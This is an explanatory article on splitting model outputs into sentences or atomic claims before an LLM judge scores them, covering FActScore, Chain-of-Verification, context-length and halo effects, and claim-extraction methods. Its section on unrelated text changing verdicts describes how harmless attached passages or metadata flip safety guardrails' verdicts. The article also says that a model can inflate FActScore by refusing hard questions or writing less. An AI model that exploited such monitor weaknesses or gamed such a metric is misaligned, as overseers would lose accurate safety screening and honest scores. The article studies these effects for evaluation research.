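# Splitting Model Outputs into Small Units Before an LLM Judge Scores Them

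## What it means to split an output before a model scores it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, usually text that another model wrote. Developers use such judges because they need to grade far more output than people have time to read. The simplest method is whole-response grading, often called holistic grading, in which the judge reads a complete answer and returns one verdict. An evaluator can instead use decomposition, which means splitting the answer into small units, such as sentences or single claims. The judge then rules on each unit, and the evaluator combines the rulings into a score. Experiments on whether decomposition makes grades more accurate have given mixed results, which depend heavily on what the evaluator splits and what the grade is supposed to measure.

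### What a judge receives and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the basic operation of an LLM judge as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material to grade, C is the context the evaluator adds, ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model, and E is the evaluation it generates. The context is typically a prompt with instructions, and it often includes a reference, meaning a trusted answer or source document to check against. The evaluation is usually a score on a scale such as 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers, and occasionally a selection from a longer list.

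Suppose a model has written this short biography of an invented chemist:

> Ilona Varga, a Hungarian chemist, grew up in Szeged and earned her degree in Vienna in 1944. She moved to Canada in 1956 and joined McGill University. She wrote a textbook on polymers there and retired in 1980.

The reference is an encyclopaedia entry, which is also invented. It agrees with the biography except on two points: in the entry, Varga took her degree in Budapest and retired in 1986.

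If the evaluator asks for a yes or no on whether the entry supports the biography, a careful judge has to answer no, just as it would if every detail were wrong. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge might return a 4, or a 3 if it penalizes date errors more heavily, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone which statements lowered it. The evaluator can also ask for reasons, but the procedure does not require the judge to examine every statement before giving them.

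### Split, judge, combine

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes a general pattern that most methods that grade by units share. These methods break the text into subclaims, check each against an outside source, then aggregate the results into one score or label. The usual unit is the atomic claim, a short statement that carries one piece of information and can be true or false by itself. The Varga biography contains about ten atomic claims.

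| Sentence | Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varga was Hungarian. | supported |
| 1 | Varga was a chemist. | supported |
| 1 | Varga grew up in Szeged. | supported |
| 1 | Varga took her degree in Vienna. | **not supported** |
| 1 | Varga took her degree in 1944. | supported |
| 2 | Varga moved to Canada. | supported |
| 2 | Varga's move took place in 1956. | supported |
| 2 | Varga joined McGill University. | supported |
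| 3 | Varga wrote a textbook on polymers. | supported |
| 3 | Varga retired in 1980. | **not supported** |

The simplest aggregation rule scores a text by its precision, the share of its claims that are supported, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A stricter rule could fail any text that contains a false claim. It would return the same "no" as the whole-response judge, but it would also identify the two false claims.

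The score depends on the size of the unit. If the evaluator had split the biography only into sentences and required each to be entirely correct, only the second would pass, and the biography would score 33%. Wanner and colleagues found a milder version of this effect among methods that all aim to produce small claims. The same biographies received different scores depending on which method split them. A unit score therefore reflects both the text and the splitting method.

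The stages can run as separate calls to a model or inside a single call, where the judge reads the whole biography, lists its claims and scores each one as it goes. The output may look identical either way, but only separate calls can have the judge score a claim without seeing the rest of the biography.

### The output, the reference or the criteria

Splitting only the output into claims does not reveal what the output omits. Suppose the encyclopaedia entry also reports that Varga headed her department and held a patent, but the biography mentions neither. To find these omissions, the evaluator has to split the reference entry and check whether the biography conveys each claim. If the entry contains twelve claims and the biography conveys eight, the biography's coverage (also called completeness or recall) is 67%.

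*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares these two directions under matched prompts and adds a design that does both. Splitting the reference also leaves a gap, because the judge is never asked about material that appears only in the output. If the biography also claimed that Varga played chess for Hungary, which the entry does not support, precision would fall to 8 out of 11 but coverage would stay at 67%.

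An evaluator can also leave both texts whole and split the grading criteria. A criterion is one requirement in a rubric or checklist, and the judge applies it to the full output. For example, the judge might check whether the biography says what Varga worked on, whether it keeps events in order, and whether it stays under 100 words. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the question. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a proposition that is either met or not. A list of claims cannot replace criteria such as order and length, because these are properties of the whole text.

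### How to tell whether a judge is right

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by having people label the same items and comparing the results. The simplest statistic is the rate of agreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of chatbot grading, reported that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Later figures vary considerably by task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and compared agreement rates from 13 of them. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

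Raw agreement overstates how well a judge performs when one label dominates. A judge that labeled all ten Varga claims "supported" without reading them would agree with a human checker on eight. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the judge that labels everything "supported", both are 0.8, so kappa is zero. Real cases are less extreme, but Li and colleagues cite one study in which 80% raw agreement came with a kappa of only 0.59.

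Many papers that use numerical scores report the correlation between judge and human scores, which shows whether the two rank items alike. A judge that marks every answer down by the same amount still correlates perfectly with the human scores, even though all of its scores are wrong. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of 0.80 or more, but only 27 of them also passed a test, based on kappa, of whether their agreement with the human scorers was at least typical of agreement among those scorers. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports the average absolute gap between judge and human grades because correlation misses constant offsets.

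The human labels are less reliable than these statistics suggest. In another study that Li and colleagues cite, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

When verdicts are binary, it also matters which way a judge errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct responses and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If the true share of correct responses is θ, the share that this judge reports will average

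0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ).

A system that is right 30% of the time appears to be right 48% of the time. When the true share is 75%, the two kinds of error cancel and the reported share is accurate on average. Above 75%, the reported share is too low. An evaluator can estimate both error rates from a sample of human labels, then invert the formula to correct the score.

The same arithmetic holds for claims. Over many biographies like Varga's, each with eight true claims and two false ones, this judge would accept 7.8 claims on average and report a precision of 78%, close to the correct 80%. Yet it would miss nearly a third of the false claims. A judge can therefore estimate precision accurately and still misjudge individual claims, which matters a great deal for the method that made claim-level grading popular.

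### From the Pyramid method to FActScore

Grading by units is older than LLM judges. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published the Pyramid method for grading summaries by hand. Annotators read several human-written summaries of the same source and mark the content units, which are clause-sized pieces of information. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that express it. A new summary's score is the total weight of the units it contains, divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units. This method splits the reference, and people do the judging. In one of the sample prompts that Gu and colleagues reprint, a model does the matching. It receives a summary and a numbered list of content units and has to identify which units follow from the summary.

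Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied a similar unit to the output. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT broke each sentence into atomic facts, and human annotators revised the result, splitting the model's facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other annotators then checked every fact against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography.

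The score of one response y, whose list of atomic facts is A(y), is

f(y) = (number of facts in A(y) that the knowledge source supports) / (number of facts in A(y)).

The FActScore of a model is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answers, so a biography with ten facts counts as much as one with forty. The average excludes refusals, and a model can raise its score by declining hard questions or by writing less. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures precision and ignores coverage. It also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. But because all facts count equally, a wrong retirement date lowers the score of Varga's biography exactly as much as a wrong profession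 would.

The strongest argument for a unit smaller than the sentence comes from the human labels. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A grader who passes or fails a mixed sentence as a whole will misdescribe it. The scores, now dated, were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could use a search engine.

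Min and colleagues then automated the checking. For each fact, their program retrieved passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asked a model whether the fact was true or false, without showing it the biography. They tried several versions. One used a small Llama model and accepted a fact only if it also passed a statistical test of its wording. Another used only ChatGPT and the retrieved passages. The F1 figures below measure how well each version identified individual unsupported facts; 100 would mean that it found all of them with no false alarms.

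| Author of the biographies | Score from human labels | Llama version: score | Llama version: F1 | ChatGPT version: score | ChatGPT version: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 83.2 | 47.6 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 61.6 | 53.3 | 72.3 | 65.8 |

The error rate below 2% in the paper's abstract applies to the total score, and only if one picks the better version for each system. The Llama version came within 1.4 points for two systems but was off by almost ten for the third. The ChatGPT version judged individual facts more accurately in every row, but its totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were further off because most of its mistakes raised the score by accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support. The Llama version made more mistakes on those two systems, but they largely cancelled out. Both versions ranked the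 three systems in the right order, which may be all that a developer comparing models needs.

### Two reasons to split

People split outputs for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is to get a list of findings that someone can inspect. An editor who learns that Varga's biography scores 80% still has to find the errors, but an editor with the table of claims can fix Vienna and 1980 in a minute. Zhang calls such claim lists and audit trails "useful products in their own right", whether or not they make the final label more accurate. They also help researchers. Because Min and colleagues had a label for every fact, they could show that precision fell towards the end of a biography and was much lower for obscure people than for famous ones. They could also recheck 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, and found that three were the annotators' mistakes.

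A list like this is useful only to the extent that its individual verdicts are correct. The Llama version scored an F1 of 53 on PerplexityAI, which means that its false alarms and missed errors together outnumbered the unsupported facts it caught. An editor working from that list would waste a lot of time.

The other reason is to get a more accurate verdict on the text as a whole. An evaluator who wants only a pass or a fail gains from splitting only if the combined verdict is right more often than a verdict from a single reading. That requires the judge to make fewer or less damaging mistakes on ten short claims than on the paragraph that contains them.

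## Why a judge that reads everything at once makes mistakes

A judge that grades a whole text in one reading faces four difficulties. It has to give a single label to a mix of good and bad content. It may lose accuracy simply because the input is long. Its impression of one part can affect its verdict on another, and it can skip checks that nobody told it to make. Researchers have measured all four, although several of the best-controlled experiments tested how well models answer questions rather than how well they grade.

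### One label for mixed content

Long factual answers are rarely entirely right or wrong. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 65B for biographies. The biographies averaged 16.6 facts, and the Llama version of FActScore rated 55.9% of them as supported. On average, then, a biography contained about nine supported facts and seven unsupported ones, a mix that a yes-or-no verdict cannot convey.

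A numerical score can reflect a mix of good and bad parts, but the instructions seldom specify how many points to deduct for a wrong date. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same judge, without a reference answer. Even the most consistent models gave a rating other than their most frequent one for a response about a quarter of the time. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, so better and worse responses often tied.

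Judges also differ from one another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had eleven models give overall scores to 1,400 English school essays from four collections. Within each collection, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of the two trained people who had scored the same essays differed by about 1%. Picking the extremes of eleven models exaggerates the contrast, but on a fairer measure of spread the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

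Asking for several smaller scores does not fix this. Sunkavalli also had twelve models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies, for a total out of 1,000. The models' average totals still differed by as much as 219 points. A choice between "supported" and "not supported" leaves less room for such differences, because the judge does not have to decide how many points to deduct for an error.

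### Length by itself

Irrelevant material can make a claim harder to judge. To isolate the effect of length, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and inserted filler between the necessary information and the question. In a separate test, they checked whether the models could still find the information and the question by asking them to recite both word for word. When filler brought the input to about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

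Du and colleagues then ruled out the other possible explanations. They replaced the filler essays with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract a model, and the two open models they tested still lost at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens. They moved the blanks to the front, so that the information was right beside the question, and still saw drops of up to 20 points. Finally, they masked the filler, so that the models processed the same words as in the short version but with a wider gap in position between the information and the question. Llama's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on school mathematics, and from 97% to 47% on a task that required adding up three of fifty listed numbers. Du and colleagues link the effect to a positional bias that models acquire in training.

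One remedy resembles claim-level grading. The model first recites the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler in the original prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only when the model can find the right information.

Larger models lose less accuracy. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, one point on multiple-choice questions and nothing on the sums, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the mathematics. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar divide on a benchmark in which a judge reads a long context and picks the better of two responses. A small model called Kev-4B was right 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens and about 20 points less at 8,000, while GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length. The items differed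 between lengths, so this is weaker evidence about length than the filler experiments. Even 2026 frontier models missed harmful actions more often in longer transcripts when researchers used them as classifiers.

### Impressions that carry over

Psychologists have known since the 1920s that a rater's general impression of a person influences the scores for specific qualities, which they call the halo effect. It is hard to measure in essay grading because good essays tend to be good in several respects. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality and the judge's severity, then measured how strongly the prediction errors correlated across the five competencies. When six inexpensive models scored all the competencies in one call, the median correlation was 0.31. With a separate call for each competency, the median was 0.16, and the correlation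 fell for five of the six models.

That result is exploratory, and a weaker halo does not necessarily make scores more accurate. Human raters show halo too. On two collections in which people had scored the same traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Still, the concern is common enough that *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made scoring one criterion per call its main setting for LLM judges.

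#### Checking a draft with and without the draft in view

A similar carry-over appears in Chain-of-Verification, Dhuliawala and colleagues' method for having a model check its own work. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and then revises the draft. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that contains the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them all in a second prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. In one example, the model's draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago.

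| Task | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier lists (precision) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Harder lists (precision) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Short factual questions (F1) | 0.46 | – | 0.48 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 60.8 | – | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task. Also separating the questions from one another made little difference on the harder lists and lowered precision on the easier ones, though each list task had only about 55 questions. This suggests that hiding the rest of the output from a grader matters more than judging each claim in a separate call.

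The model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly, while about 17% of the names in the drafted lists were correct. Part of that gap arises because recalling where a given person was born is easier than naming people born in a given place. The largest gain on biographies, from 63.7 to 71.4, came from an extra step that explicitly compared each answer with the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions in separate prompts, because the model tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained. A judge asked whether an isolated claim is true is answering a yes-or-no question of this kind.

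#### Unrelated text that changes the verdict

Irrelevant context can change a safety classifier's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's incoming requests and its replies for harmful content. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached, as a chatbot with a search function might attach them. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across models. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guardrails screened replies, attaching passages to the request changed 8.4% of the verdicts on identical replies. Attaching just one passage produced most of the effect, so length is probably not the main cause.

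Irrelevant text can also make judges stricter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) added metadata, such as version strings, to the written policy that four judges applied. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. In all, 35 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe and 8 from unsafe to safe.

A judge that scores many items in one call has the other items and its own earlier verdicts in its context. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 unrelated items per task, both one at a time and in random groups of 25. One model graded a correct student answer as correct on its own and in one group, but as partly correct in two other groups, each time with high confidence. On student answers and harmful social-media comments, moving the items to new groups changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Sensitivity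 to trivial changes, such as a reworded instruction, explained only part of this. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On star ratings of reviews, where most items are clear-cut, the five smaller models changed fewer than 4%.

Xie and Alanwar explain with a simple model why small influences flip so many decisions. Suppose the judge gives each item a hidden score and says yes when the score exceeds a threshold. If the context contributes a share D of the variance in these scores, and the threshold sits at the median, two different contexts lead to different decisions with probability

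arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π.

A context that accounts for only 1% of the variance therefore flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%.

Yet grading items one at a time, which made each verdict independent of its neighbours, was hardly more accurate than grading them in groups. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, and grouping changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010.

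Separate calls also don't protect a judge from bad evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge a plausible but wrong source raised its false accusations from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, and the judge found no additional errors. Judging a claim against the wrong passage carries the same risk, however short the claim is.

#### Style and length as impressions

Judges do not simply prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired 50 answers with versions that added words but no new facts, and also used pairs in which the longer answer was more complete. All five judges could recognise completeness. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer in the first set of pairs, and picked the more complete answer 96% of the time in the second.

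Style is hard to rule out as an influence on a judge's scores. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) shows that simple predictors using only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge may therefore agree with people partly because both respond to the same surface features.

A judge can miss a serious failure in a very long answer that makes a good overall impression. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12,000-token answer to a computational chemistry question about how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer covered software syntax and general background at length but gave the actual problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while human graders gave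 it 5.87. Checking its claims one by one might not have lowered the score, because background material can be true without addressing the problem, so the judge needed a list of what the user had asked for.

### Checks that nobody listed

In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a list helps. They gave four judges 100 programs in COBOL, an old business programming language, each with several deliberate errors. Without help, the judges reported 45% to 63% of the known issues. The researchers then ran a simple program that searches for more than 30 types of error and pasted its findings into the judges' prompts. With these findings, the best judge reported 74%. All these figures are probably too high, because the "known" issues included only those that the program or the unaided judge had found.

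With the list of hints in their prompts, however, the judges mentioned only 45% to 70% of the issues they had found without it. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but Fandina and colleagues think the hints drew the judges' attention away from everything else. If so, evaluators should not rely on a judge with a checklist to notice problems that aren't on it.

Many of the errors the judges overlooked were omissions, such as a missing check on whether a file operation had succeeded. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which models reviewed answer keys with deliberate defects and caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times more often than missing ones. The proposed explanation is that a reviewer can question only the entries it can name, so it needs a list of what should be there to confirm that nothing is missing. An evaluator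 who splits the encyclopaedia entry has such a list, which includes Varga's missing patent.

### When splitting should win

Splitting removes some errors and introduces others. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for comparing the two. It covers systems that cut a long input into consecutive chunks of roughly equal length. A worker model processes each chunk, and a manager model combines the results.

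The framework separates three kinds of loss. Task noise arises when the answer depends on connections between chunks. If one section of a report dates a merger to 2019 and another dates it to 2021, a worker given only one section cannot detect the contradiction. Model noise is model error that grows with the length of the input. Aggregator noise comes from combining partial results badly, even when each is correct.

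Xu and colleagues define fidelity, ρ, as the share of the ideal score that a system keeps. It is a product of three ratios:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model).

The task term is the score that the best possible manager could reach from perfect chunk results, divided by the ideal score. The aggregator term is the real manager's score divided by the best possible manager's score, both from perfect chunk results. The model term is the fraction of the real manager's score that remains when the workers' actual results replace the perfect ones. Multiplying the three terms gives the share of the ideal score that the system keeps. If they are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, the system keeps 81%, more than a single reading that keeps 70%. If connections between chunks matter so much that the task term drops to 0.60, the system keeps only 51%, less than the single reading.

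Taking L = −log ρ turns the product into a sum, so splitting wins whenever

L(task) + L(aggregator) + L(model, on chunks) < L(single reading).

If the input length T grows while the chunk size c stays fixed, there are T/c chunks. If each chunk adds a loss of at most b, and the losses from cutting and recombining are at most dT for some constant d, the total loss from splitting is at most (b/c + d)T, which grows linearly with T. If the loss from a single reading grows faster than linearly, it must exceed this bound beyond some length T₀, so splitting always has the lower loss for longer inputs. Weaker workers make the bound steeper and increase T₀, but such a length still exists. For example, if the loss from a single reading were aT², T₀ would be at most (b/c + d)/a.

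The conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold for every model or task. A model whose accuracy levels off on long inputs may never reach the crossing point, and some tasks need more connections between chunks as the text gets longer. The argument also doesn't establish the value of T₀ in practice, so Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The table compares a single reading with the best of several chunk sizes. This slightly favors the chunked results because the best size was chosen after the test.

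| Task | GPT-4o-mini: whole | GPT-4o-mini: chunks | Llama-3.1-70B: whole | Llama-3.1-70B: chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a stored value | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarise | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
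| Identify a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On the number task, weaker models reading in chunks beat a stronger model reading everything at once. GPT-4o found the right number 67% of the time in lists of 1,000 tokens but only 33% of the time when it read 128,000 tokens at once. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B beat that 33% at every chunk size from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The weaker models could not beat GPT-4o on the lookup task, because it scored 100% when it read everything at once.

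This method is unusually well suited to finding a number. If each worker returns the two smallest numbers in its chunk, the second-smallest number overall must be among them, so splitting the input doesn't lose the answer. Accuracy was lower when workers were told only to answer the original question for their own chunk, a clear example of aggregator noise.

By contrast, identifying a masked character requires clues from conversations spread across the whole script. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens and 0.17 with chunks of 64,000, which is still no better than its score when it read the whole script at once.

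None of the six tasks involves grading, and all the models in the table date from 2024, so the results apply to LLM judges only by analogy at best. Checking every date in a report against a source resembles the number task, since each date can be right or wrong on its own. Deciding whether the report's argument is coherent is more like identifying the character.

### Longer outputs are not always harder to judge

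If length were the main obstacle, judges would do worse as outputs get longer. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, LongJudgeBench, can be used to test this on real grading tasks. It contains 1,966 outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, along with expert judgments. Outputs in earlier benchmarks for judges averaged fewer than 500 tokens.

The judges read each output whole and did poorly. Across 32 combinations of model and prompt, average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%. Guessing between two options would give 50%. Chen and colleagues also counted a case as wrong when the input was too long for the model or the model refused to grade it, so only part of the shortfall reflects bad judgment.

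The length experiment used four of the stronger models, without references or rubrics. It divided the items in each dataset into four equal groups by output length.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Accuracy from the shortest to the longest group |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports with original formatting | 10,131 | generally falls |
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | generally falls |
| Long chains of reasoning | 3,053 | generally falls |
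| Research reports in plain text | 18,013 | peaks around the second group |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | does not fall, and rises for some models |
| Clinical reviews | 4,764 | no consistent direction |

The average output length in a dataset does not predict whether the judge's accuracy falls as outputs get longer. Accuracy falls with length on the reasoning chains, the shortest outputs in the benchmark, but does not fall steadily on the plain-text reports, the second longest.

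These results are consistent with the filler experiments. Du and colleagues changed only the length, whereas the longer outputs in LongJudgeBench may also answer harder or easier questions. The extra text in LongJudgeBench is also part of what the judge grades. A longer story, for instance, gives the judge more evidence of the author's style. The benchmark shows that an evaluator cannot infer from length alone that a judge will do badly, but it does not show that length is harmless.

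Accuracy depended more on what the judge had to check against. Adding a reference made the prompt longer, yet it raised average accuracy from 53% to 59%. On the reasoning chains, where the task is to decide whether the final answer is correct, it raised accuracy from 55% to 82%. Rubrics raised accuracy on the plain-text research reports from 55% to 71% but lowered it on the clinical reviews. Supplying both worked slightly less well on average than supplying the reference alone.

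Chen and colleagues did not test splitting, so the three datasets on which accuracy falls do not show that it would have helped. For example, judges did worse on longer scientific surveys, but splitting the surveys might not help because experts had ranked them partly on their structure, which a judge cannot assess from one chunk at a time.

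## How a text is cut into units that can be judged alone

A judge cannot grade a survey's structure from isolated pieces, but it can check facts that way if each piece keeps its original meaning. Whether a piece keeps its meaning depends on its size and how it was produced.

### Kinds of unit

An evaluator could take four kinds of unit from the Varga biography.

| Unit | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
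|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | "her degree in Vienna in 1944. She moved to Canada in 1956 and joined" | Neighbouring statements and their order | Separate verdicts for separate facts, and whatever lies beyond the cut |
| Sentence | "She moved to Canada in 1956 and joined McGill University." | The author's wording and the links within the sentence | The identity of "she", and separate verdicts on the move, its date and the job |
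| Atomic claim | "Varga moved to Canada." | One fact in plain language | Links to other facts, such as the order of events |
| Triple | (Varga, moved to, Canada) | One relation between two things, in a form that a program can look up in a database | Dates, conditions and attributions, unless further triples carry them |

A simple program can cut text into chunks by length and find most sentence boundaries, but extracting atomic claims or triples requires a language model or a grammatical parser. Triples are risky for hedged statements. If a text reports that some historians believe Varga moved to Canada, the triple in the table turns their belief into a fact. A full sentence can include the qualification, although a poor splitter may still drop it.

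Atomic claims have no natural smallest size. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. A splitter can divide it by state, then continue to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

One way to decide where to stop splitting is to define the unit by its content. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) restates their definition of such a claim as one that describes a single event or state, with all the modifiers needed to identify it, and that a reliable outside source could confirm or refute. A splitter that followed this rule would leave "Varga earned her degree in Vienna in 1944" whole. It would extract about seven claims from the biography instead of ten, and five of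 the seven would be supported. Precision would fall from 80% to 71%, because the wrong city would make the whole claim unsupported and the correct year would earn no credit.

### What makes a good split

Most researchers agree on four requirements, though they use different names for them.

Each unit has to follow from the text being split. Wanner and colleagues use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" to show how splits fail. If the splitter adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer", the judge will reject a claim the text never made and lower the text's score for the splitter's mistake.

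The units should keep every checkable detail in the text. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a splitter that turns "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into two claims, that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Both claims follow from the sentence, but neither contains a number. If the original sentence had 60 instead of 50, a judge given only these claims would miss the error.

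Each unit should contain a single fact. "Charles Babbage was a philosopher and food critic" contains two, and a reference might confirm only that he was a philosopher. The judge would then have to give one verdict on a partly supported claim, which is the problem splitting is meant to solve.

Finally, each unit should stand alone. Suppose a text says that John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulating AI or health care, and the judge would then reject a claim that was true of what he said on the podcast. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so secured Bush's presidency looks incomplete, but only one court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson conclude that missing context matters only when adding it would change the verdict,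 which an evaluator may not discover until after the check.

### Extraction step by step

The simplest extraction prompts, such as FActScore's, give a model a sentence and a few worked examples and ask for the independent facts in the sentence. The model then tries to split everything, including opinions and advice, and has to guess what unclear phrases mean. Claimify, a method from Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research, deals with both problems before splitting anything.

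Claimify takes a question and its answer, and uses a standard program to split the answer into sentences. A model then processes one sentence at a time, with the question and some neighbouring sentences as context. In the selection step, the model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable, then keeps it, discards it, or rewrites it without the uncheckable parts. For the flag sentence, a good rewrite would drop "iconic".

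In the disambiguation step, the model looks for phrases, such as "they" or "next year", and grammar that could be read in more than one way. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, most readers would match energy to A and agriculture to B, so the model rewrites the sentence to say that. If the context describes both companies only as environmental pioneers, readers could not settle on one meaning. Claimify then drops the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear.

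Claimify dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the model. Any errors in the dropped sentences go unchecked unless the evaluator passes those sentences to a person.

In the last step, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims and adds any inferred context in brackets. If the question was about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The brackets mark words that did not come from the sentence and are therefore less reliable.

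VeriScore does all this in one prompt. The model reads a sentence with its neighbours and returns either a list of verifiable claims, rewritten to stand alone, or a note that there are none. In Song and colleagues' evaluation, human raters found its claims more sensible than those of competing methods across eight kinds of long-form task. Researchers still use the method with newer models, such as GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

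#### Testing the extractors

Metropolitansky and Larson compared the two methods and two others on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three people labeled the 6,490 sentences in those answers, and 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. Each extraction method ran on GPT-4o, which also graded the results using separate prompts.

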